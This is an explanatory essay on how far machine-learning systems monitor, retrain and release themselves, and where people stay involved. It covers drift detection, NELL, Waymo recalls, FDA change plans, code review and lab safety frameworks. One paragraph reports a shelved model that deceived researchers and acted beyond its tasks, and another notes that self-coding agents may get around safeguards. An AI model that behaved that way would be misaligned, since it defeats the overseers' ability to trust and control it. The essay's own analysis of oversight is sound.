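The detector stores the values of *p* and *s* from when *p* + *s* was lowest (*p*₀ and *s*₀). It signals a warning when *p* + *s* reaches *p*₀ + 2*s*₀ and drift when it reaches *p*₀ + 3*s*₀.

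Suppose a filter has made 30 errors in 1,000 messages, its best performance so far. Then *p*₀ is 3% and *s*₀ is about 0.54%, so the warning threshold is 4.08% and the drift threshold is 4.62%. Spammers now change their wording, and the filter gets 10% of new messages wrong.

| Messages so far | Errors so far | *p* | *p* + *s* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 3.00% | 3.54% | Normal |
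| 1,050 | 35 | 3.33% | 3.89% | Normal |
| 1,100 | 40 | 3.64% | 4.20% | Warning |
| 1,200 | 50 | 4.17% | 4.74% | Drift |

In this example, Gama and colleagues' method gives a warning after about 80 new messages and declares drift after about 180. It then trains a new model on the messages that arrived in between, without anyone's approval. In a company, an administrator would usually check that the alarm reflected a lasting change and not, say, one badly formatted mailing, and would compare the old and new models before the new one went live. She would also notice here that a hundred messages is very little to train on.

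A long record of good performance makes the detector slower. If the filter had handled 100,000 messages with the same 3% error rate, the detector would need about 1,560 new messages to signal drift instead of 180, because the old successes dilute the new errors. Somebody therefore has to decide how much history to keep.

The detector also needs data on which answers were wrong. Users supply it when they move a legitimate message out of the junk folder, but they may not look there for a week, or ever. Detectors that monitor only the inputs don't have to wait for these corrections, but they miss any change in what users want.

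### Why adaptation separates automated from autonomous

The 2020 review *AutonoML* uses this loop to distinguish autonomous from automated machine learning. An automated system finds and deploys a good model with little human help, while an autonomous one can also keep adjusting that model by itself as conditions change. The review lists adaptation, along with training, validation, testing and deployment, as a mode that any autonomous system must support. It defines adaptation as retuning a model when its quality declines, which requires a stream of new data and repeated tests.

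The reasoning is convincing for tasks that change. If a tool builds an excellent filter and then stops, a person must notice each time the filter fails and restart the tool. The condition seems too strict for tasks that never change. A program that has taught itself chess doesn't need to adapt, and it would be odd to call its learning less autonomous for that reason.

Khuat and colleagues repeated the condition in 2022, when researchers had only recently begun experimenting with AutoML systems that keep running after deployment. They also thought people would probably never stop supervising such systems.

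### NELL and the baked goods

One of the longest experiments in continuous learning started in January 2010, when a program at Carnegie Mellon University began reading the web around the clock. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) describe the program, NELL (Never-Ending Language Learner), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*. They gave it 123 categories, such as cities and companies, and 55 relations, such as which company makes which product, with a handful of examples for each. NELL then repeatedly searched web pages for new facts, added those it rated most likely to be correct to its knowledge base, and retrained its search methods on the enlarged knowledge base.

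After 67 days NELL had collected 242,453 beliefs, of which an estimated 74% were correct. Accuracy fell during the run, from about 90% for beliefs collected in the first third to 57% for those collected in the last third.

Steve Lohr's October 2010 *New York Times* article, *Aiming to Learn as We Do, a Machine Teaches Itself*, describes how one of NELL's errors led to others. NELL had learned to recognise pies, breads and cakes as baked goods, and then put "Internet cookies" in the same category. Because people write about deleting both cookies and files, it inferred that computer files were probably baked goods too.

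A drift detector would not have caught this, because the web had not changed and NELL checked new facts against its existing beliefs. The researchers had left NELL alone for about six months, and then began reviewing each category and relation for about five minutes every two weeks. For the original 178 categories and relations, that would come to about 15 hours per round. This was little time for a program that read continuously, but it supplied outside judgement that NELL could not produce itself. By 2018 its knowledge base held 120 million beliefs with varying degrees of confidence, according to *Never-Ending Learning* by Mitchell, Cohen and colleagues.

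### Retraining on a schedule

Many companies retrain at fixed intervals instead of detecting drift. In the interviews for *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, engineers reported intervals from an hour to several months. A schedule needs no error counts and is easy to automate, but it isn't tied to when the world changes. If a company retrains its spam filter every 30 days and spammers change their methods at a random moment, the filter will be out of date for an average of 15 days before the next retraining begins. In a month when spammers' methods don't change, retraining achieves nothing and could still introduce a fault.

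Engineers limit that risk by releasing a new model in stages. They may first run it alongside the old one without letting it affect users, then give it a small share of the traffic, and keep the old version as a fallback. Software can handle each stage if somebody has already specified what counts as a failure, so people make that decision once instead of approving every release. For example, a rule might restore the old filter whenever users rescue 50% more messages than in the previous week.

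### Language models that change their own weights

Most language models do not learn from use. Their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed until the developer releases a new version. A chatbot can look up recent news or keep notes about a user, but doing so does not change its weights.

SEAL, a method from researchers at MIT, lets a language model produce its own updates. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. In one experiment, the model had to absorb the contents of short passages:

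1. The model reads a passage and writes notes on it, such as a list of facts that follow from the text.
2. Software trains a copy of the model on the passage and the notes.
3. The updated copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. Notes that led to better answers become training examples, from which the original model learns to write more useful notes.

With no update, a model with 7 billion parameters answered 32.7% of the questions correctly. Training on the passage alone raised this only to 33.5%, and adding notes the model wrote before any practice raised it to 39.7%. After two rounds of practice in writing notes, the score was 47.0%. Training with notes by GPT-4.1, a more capable model, gave 46.3%. The model had therefore learned something about how to teach itself, as well as the contents of the passages.

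SEAL automates the third and fourth steps of the loop, gathering data and retraining. People chose the passages, and the practice rounds relied on questions with known answers. SEAL does not determine when the model needs an update or whether an updated copy is fit for release. Testing one set of notes took 30 to 45 seconds because each test includes a small training run.

The more serious problem is forgetting. When Zweiger and colleagues had the model update itself on one passage after another, its answers about the earlier passages got worse. The same weights store many pieces of knowledge, so learning a new fact can damage old ones. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) measured this damage in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. After ordinary training on new facts, a model's score on a separate set of general questions fell by 89%. With a common method that adjusts only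 a small set of added weights, it fell by 71%. Their own method gives the model a large memory and changes only the parts that the new facts use much more than other text does. With that method, the score fell by 11%, and the model learned the new facts equally well.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tries another remedy. Two copies of a model act as teacher and student, and only the teacher is given a worked example in its prompt. The student learns from the teacher's feedback on the student's own answers, which keeps it closer to its earlier behaviour. The student forgot much less than a model trained directly on the examples, but people still had to supply the examples.

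These results make unattended updating more plausible than it was in 2024, but they come from experiments that ended with a known test. The developer of a deployed chatbot has no complete list of the abilities an update must preserve. If an update improved the chatbot's knowledge of tax law but slightly damaged its Portuguese, the developer would find out only by testing its Portuguese or hearing from users.

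### Who repairs a driverless taxi?

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week on city streets. Its cars act with high autonomy, at level 4 on the scale for driving automation. But Bryan Reimer of MIT, interviewed in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), objects to calling them autonomous because of the "human components behind the scenes". His remark follows a description of the remote staff who help when a car runs into difficulty, but it applies even better to the people who change the software.

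Machines do part of the work of monitoring and retraining. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a simulator that trains and tests the driving software, and an AI critic that evaluates its driving and identifies weaknesses. A later Waymo post (2026) explains that the simulator has to make other cars react to the simulated car, because cars in replayed recordings would carry on unchanged if it braked. This system could automate much of the detection, data gathering, training and testing, although Waymo's posts do not measure how much human work remains.

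Waymo relies on people to judge whether its software is ready for release. *Safe to Deploy* (2025) sets out twelve criteria for that judgement and gives a steering committee and a Safety Board roles in it. *Sharing our safety framework* (2020) describes a field safety programme that collects concerns from employees, riders and the public once the cars are on the road.

The clearest account of who does what comes from the reports that Waymo must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, when it recalls its cars. These recalls are usually software updates that do not require a garage visit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that entered construction zones on freeways.

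| Stage | School buses, 2025 | Construction zones, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Field monitoring found the first known case, from 22 September | A safety committee reviewed six cases in Phoenix from April, then seven near San Francisco from 18 May |
| Immediate response | None reported | The committee restricted freeway driving after each group of cases |
| Diagnosis and repair | Engineers found the cause and wrote new software in October | Waymo changed how the software recognises construction zones and ranks them against other hazards |
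| Approval | The committee decided on 30 October to release the change early | The Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall on 8 June |
| Release | In stages, 5 to 17 November, after validation | 16 to 29 June |

The school bus fault came from a software update, not from a change in the world. The release, dated 20 August 2025, was meant to improve the driving and altered how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then treated themselves as blocking the bus and moved off to get out of its way. The cars received 12 citations from late September to mid-November, though nobody was hit in these cases. A system that retrained itself without people would need to catch side effects like this one as well as changes on the road.

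The repair may have been incomplete. After many more cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses, the regulator opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the repair had worked. Most of the violations came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

The construction zone repair did not last either. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and passenger rides gradually returned in late July, according to Sataua. Rivers (2026) reports eight more incidents with closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. In one, on 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, a car tried to get round highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo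 changed its software on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, but three more cars entered coned-off lanes on 9 November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused freeway rides in all its markets the same day. It continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). On 19 November the company filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned intersections where police direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had finished the update for that problem on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy at the end of the month.

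Pausing the rides kept the cars off the roads where they had made the mistake, but it did not change how the software handled cones. Restricting where the cars drive is much quicker than correcting the software. In May, Waymo's committee restricted freeway driving one day after seven cars had entered construction lanes, while the new software took another four weeks. Waymo used a similar stopgap after problems with flooded roads. According to a letter from NHTSA, the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a full remedy.

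These incidents were too rare for a simple error count to be much use, since eleven cases in 40 days would hardly change an average across a fleet of this size. People, or software designed to spot such cases, have to recognise a single one as serious. Even then, the right correction may not be obvious. Waymo's cars had entered construction zones partly because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, and overcorrecting could create new dangers.

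An autonomy profile for Waymo's cars would therefore show high autonomy in execution and much lower autonomy in improvement. The recall reports may understate autonomy in improvement, since they cover failures serious enough to reach a regulator, and routine updates could involve far less human work. The reports also omit who carried out the validation and how much of it was automatic.

A car can drive well even if it relies heavily on people to improve its software. Waymo found that its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. But Reimer points out that the software keeps changing, so versions no longer on the road drove many of those miles.

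### Who may approve a change?

California's freeway ban will last until Waymo shows the state that it has corrected the problem. Better software alone is not enough to end the ban, because people outside the company must now approve the fix.

Medical regulators have tried to avoid repeating such approvals for every update. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a model that ought to be retrained every few months, this could mean a new application each time. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future changes in advance. The FDA's guidance for AI devices, published in final form in December 2024, asks for three things:

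- a description of the planned changes, including whether software will make them automatically or people will make them by hand;
- a protocol for gathering data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, with the results that an update must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will control the risks.

Suppose a program flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new types of scanner, provided that each new version finds at least 92% of the strokes in a hidden set of scans. Only versions that meet this threshold can go to hospitals without another application, and a version that also looks for tumours would fall outside the plan.

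The FDA still has to approve the rules for changing the model, but not each change. In principle, a device could then complete the loop many times with no required human step, as long as it stayed within the plan. Approving rules in advance works best for changes the maker can foresee. It would have helped less with Waymo's school bus fault, which came from an unexpected interaction between a new prediction method and an older rule about not blocking buses. Testing every update on the same hidden scans would also make the test less trustworthy over time, so a plan for frequent retraining needs a supply of new scans.

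AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether a new model is ready. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

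OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be especially good at working without human help. Greater autonomy made the release decision more important, because a user who leaves an agent alone for hours is less likely to notice when it exceeds its instructions. If OpenAI had written its release standard as minimum scores, software could have enforced it, but people would still have had to choose the scores and decide what to do if the model narrowly missed one.

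## Which steps should people keep?

Even if software can do a lifecycle step alone, there may be good reasons to keep a person involved, and they vary from step to step. This applies to OpenAI, which could hand its release decisions to a program that checks minimum scores, and to a hospital that could act on a model's stroke diagnoses without a doctor looking at the scans.

### What people contribute

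People can set the goals of a process, catch its errors, stop it and take responsibility for the result. Each role requires a different kind of involvement.

Goals matter most in problem formulation and setting an evaluation. People would remain the authority on what they want even if machines were better at everything else.

The case for having people catch errors depends on how well they do it. If software finds more mislabelled messages than the administrator does and raises fewer false alarms, her check adds little. Whether a person's check is worth keeping can differ between steps and change from year to year.

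People can halt a process if they are able to intervene, even if no step requires them. This fails when an agent works too fast for anyone to intervene or does something irreversible. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, warns that emergency switches and rollbacks might not work on AI agents. A person has real control over an irreversible action only if it needs their approval beforehand.

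Someone who answers for a model's results needs to understand the model, not just sign off on it. If a bank refuses a customer a loan, she may want an explanation from somebody who can change the decision. An employee can explain it only if he understands what the model does and why the bank relies on it.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue against building agents with full autonomy, which they define as "writing and executing their own code beyond predefined constraints". They rank agents on five levels by how much a model controls the program around it. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between paths, selects tools and decides whether to continue. Only agents at the top level, where the model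 writes new code and runs it, count as fully autonomous.

They give three reasons. First, the language models behind most new agents make mistakes that are hard to predict, and a mistake in one step can carry over into the next. Second, up to the fourth level, developers control which code an agent can use, so they can block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code, however, can open security holes that no developer foresaw and may find a way around its safeguards. Third, an agent can save people time without full autonomy. The last step to full autonomy therefore adds a great deal of risk and, in their view, no clear benefit.

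They support this with a nuclear false alarm from 1980. American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

The argument is most convincing for irreversible errors. A human check can be worth having for these even if people are worse than the machine on average, because they may notice the one disastrous mistake that it misses. But the false alarm is better evidence for independent checks than for human ones, since software could also have compared the warning systems.

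The claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues themselves accept that accurate agents become more helpful and efficient as their autonomy increases. Removing the last human steps can save a lot of time once machines have sped up everything else. Supporters of full autonomy also hope that very capable systems could compensate for human error and help with problems such as climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such systems.

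Their definition has become harder to apply because, by 2026, agents routinely wrote and ran new code. In PostTrainBench, for example, an agent did this to improve a small language model. It had a time limit, one graphics processor and a list of rules, so whether it was fully autonomous depends on whether those count as predefined constraints. The proposal now makes most sense as a demand that people set limits an agent cannot rewrite.

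The definition also covers only autonomy in acting. A fraud detector could choose its own data, retrain itself and release a new version every night without being fully autonomous in this sense, as long as it wrote no code. Many of the same worries would apply to it. A 2024 statement by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, does cover learning: it would let an AI system copy or improve itself only if people expressly agreed and helped. A strict reading would forbid even a spam filter's auto-learning, unless switching the feature on counts as approval.

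### When a human check makes things worse

People are slow and make mistakes too, so adding a reviewer does not always reduce errors. Suppose that software gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors but also wrongly overrules a share *f* of the correct decisions. The review leaves fewer errors than before only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

If the software makes 10,000 decisions with an error rate of 1%, it gets 100 of them wrong. A tired reviewer who catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overrules 1% of the correct decisions leaves 70 errors and adds 99, for a total of 169. An alert reviewer who catches 80% of the errors and overrules only 0.1% of the correct decisions brings the total down to about 30. As the software improves, it gets harder for a reviewer to help. At an error rate of 0.1%, a reviewer who catches 30% of the errors reduces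 the total only by wrongly overruling fewer than about 3 in every 10,000 correct decisions. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but preventing one disaster could justify hundreds of needless corrections.

Insisting on experts also limits who can use machine learning. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland (2021), in *Fits and Starts*, interviewed 29 data scientists, analysts and managers about AutoML. One said that people with doctorates could always build a better model but were too busy, so many analysts had to choose between a decent model and none. Another compared careless use of AutoML to "giving a loaded gun to a child" and wanted to restrict it to data scientists.

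Their interviews also show how speed and oversight conflict. One participant saw plenty of room for people in the loop, yet reported that the manual part was "getting cut out as much as possible". Charts might have helped people check the models, but many participants found good ones too slow to make. Crisan and Fiore-Gartland recommend that, for most of the work, people guide the software without directing every step. Only eight of the 29 participants were actively using AutoML, and the interviews predate capable language models, so they are better evidence of the conflict than of how companies handle it today.

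### Taking over after a failure

Psychologists have studied what happens when automation breaks down and a person has to take over. In 2014, Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation in fields such as aviation and process control. They counted a system as more automated if it had a higher level of automation within one of the four functions in Parasuraman and colleagues' model, or if it also automated a later function. The table shows the average rank correlation with the degree of automation, on a scale from −1 to 1.

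| Measure | Experiments | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve performance while it worked but to leave people less prepared to take over when it failed. The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments that compared software that only analyses information with software that also chooses an action. In these, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown, though the second figure seems to rest on only two experiments. Onnasch and colleagues recommend that people stay partly involved in choosing and carrying out actions when it matters that they can take over.

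Most of the experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, also doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces. The experiments concern autonomy in acting, so nobody had to select data or repair a model. By analogy, an engineer who has not trained a model by hand for two years might well struggle to find out why automatic retraining has failed, but the experiments did not test this.

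### More code than people can review

Software companies offer more recent evidence because they record who reviewed each code change. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had asked them to double their output with AI. Active developers averaged 21.2 code changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

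The number of changes at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. The next table converts these percentages to rough amounts, with the early volume set at 100.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
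|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With human approval but no comment | 50 | 146 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore commenting on more changes than before, but changes that no person had reviewed increased ninefold.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. It probably would have risen if human reviewers had been catching many serious faults that the AI reviewers missed, so this is some evidence that software can take over part of the checking. He et al. interpret it only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Reversals don't capture faults that nobody has noticed yet or code that will be hard to maintain. The company also had unusually generous access to AI tools, so other companies may get different results.

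Limited review is common elsewhere too. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes in its GitHub data received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. People often took part by steering an agent instead of assessing the code themselves. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people and AI wrote code together, contributors with little ownership of a project's code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members.

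Many code reviewers still supervise AI. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39% to 46% of the developers surveyed, depending on the task, had AI draft review comments with a person in the loop, and 13% to 23% let it do so autonomously. Two thirds edited, checked or discussed the comments.

Anthropic expects the same problem in AI research, according to *Comprehension Audits*. It predicts that human review will delay development if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it.

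### Keeping reviewers able to review

Two of the researchers who opposed fully autonomous agents in 2025 have since criticised the usual alternative, human oversight. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing an agent wears down the abilities that oversight requires. People who have to approve many requests in a row stop reading them closely. They also get less practice at the underlying task, which makes an agent's mistakes harder to recognise.

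Careless approvals can affect what an agent learns as well as what it does. Developers often train models on users' feedback, so if a tired user accepts a smooth but wrong explanation, the next version may learn to produce more explanations like it. An autonomy profile would list the approval under execution, but the damage would occur in data collection and improvement.

This feedback loop is possible, but Mitchell and colleagues have not yet demonstrated it. Their evidence of declining skills comes largely from older forms of automation, essay writing with AI, and developers' own reports. Critics might object that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks permission to act partway through a long plan, which is harder to follow.

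They propose many remedies. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's, or regularly do the task without AI. Organisations could stop people from approving work they stand to benefit from. Organisations could also plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, which would give an estimate of *c* in the formula above. A drawback of such monitoring is that an employer could use the same data to judge staff performance.

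*Comprehension Audits* goes further for AI research, proposing that independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a change to a training method, and question the people responsible for it without letting them use AI during the interview. If nobody could explain an important part, work on it would stop until somebody could. The paper cites a randomised study by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI to learn a programming library understood it less well than those who did not, and were no faster on average. The audits would help people understand what they approve, but they would also limit research to what people can explain, and competitors that did not use them could move faster.

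### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines AI systems in nearly the same words as the OECD, as systems that work with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. The Act's preamble defines autonomy as a degree of independence from human involvement, which mainly concerns how a system acts. It defines adaptiveness as self-learning that changes a system during use. The Act does not require any particular level of autonomy, and a system with a fixed model can still qualify.

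The duties on human oversight apply to high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, override its outputs and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. These duties apply while the system is in use, so they concern autonomy in acting. Most of them ensure that people can intervene but do not require human approval. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

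Other parts of the Act deal with learning. They set standards for training data and require developers to limit harmful feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, unless the developer described the change in advance, much as in the FDA's plans for medical devices. These provisions regulate the quality of the data and the updates but don't specify whether a person or a program selects the data and approves each new version.

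Assessors can treat the two kinds of autonomy separately. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) has one heading for autonomy and control, which includes how people and a system divide tasks. It has a separate heading, "control of dynamics", which recurs under fairness, transparency and reliability.

### Thresholds for automated AI research

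AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds at which a model's abilities call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two tests for automated AI research, and meeting either is enough:

- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
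- AI progress has doubled its pace, or Anthropic expects it to, and the automation of research is a plausible main cause.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the usual yearly gain is 3 × 3 = 9-fold, and the gain at double the pace would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches the higher one if it is a superhuman research scientist or brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. Google DeepMind's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* also separates acceleration from automation. A model reaches its automation threshold if it can do all the work of any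 Google team trying to improve AI, at a similar cost.

All three frameworks concern both acting and learning, because the research agent's task is to build another model. When the agent chooses data and runs tests without people, it acts autonomously, and the model it builds gains autonomy in learning.

The tests for replacing researchers measure what a model could do, so a company could pass one while its staff still approved every experiment. The tests for acceleration measure the result, which is weak evidence of who did the work. A laboratory could double its pace while people chose every research question, or automate almost everything and miss the threshold because it lacked computing power. *Comprehension Audits* cites Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a general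 request while a person supervises and approves the output. That figure measures the division of labour more directly, but it doesn't identify which tasks make up the 26%.

Anthropic would not have to keep people in any particular step after reaching its threshold. The planned measures include much stronger security, outside review of its risk reports, and complete logs of AI development, which Anthropic would use AI to analyse. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of the policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone.

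### What a regulator could see in a profile

Suppose two banks use machine learning to decide on loans. Bank A says its system has a human in the loop, and Bank B calls its own fully automated. Here are their hypothetical profiles.

| Step | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | People | People |
| Data source selection | Software | People |
| Labelling | Software, from repayments and loan officers' decisions | People, from repayments |
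| Setting the evaluation | People, once, three years ago | People, for each version |
| Running the evaluation | Software | Software |
| Deployment | Software | A committee must approve |
| Execution | A loan officer must approve each decision | Software, with a right of appeal |
| Improvement | Software, every night | Engineers, once a year |

Bank A's model can change 365 times a year without anyone examining a new version. The bank's label makes it seem more cautious, and it could more easily show that people oversee each decision, but a loan officer who saw one application at a time would probably not notice if the approval rate in one district fell slowly from 60% to 45%. The officers' decisions also become training data, so if they tended to accept the software's recommendations, the next model would look more accurate than it is.

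Bank B's customers face a different risk. A person has checked the model, but nobody checks an individual refusal unless the customer appeals, and some customers who are wrongly refused never do.

A regulator with only the two labels might leave Bank A alone and tell Bank B to add loan officers. With the profiles, it could ask Bank A to have somebody review new versions or to limit how far the model may change, and ask Bank B to check a random sample of refusals.

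The profile would also need numbers, because "must approve" doesn't specify how much attention each decision gets. If each of Bank A's officers approves 240 decisions in an eight-hour day, each decision gets two minutes. If applications triple and the bank increases its number of officers by only half, as happened with the code reviewers, that falls to one minute, but the entry in the table stays the same. The regulator could ask for the time per decision and the share of planted errors that officers catch. It would have to verify these figures itself from time to time, since the banks would otherwise be assessing their own oversight.
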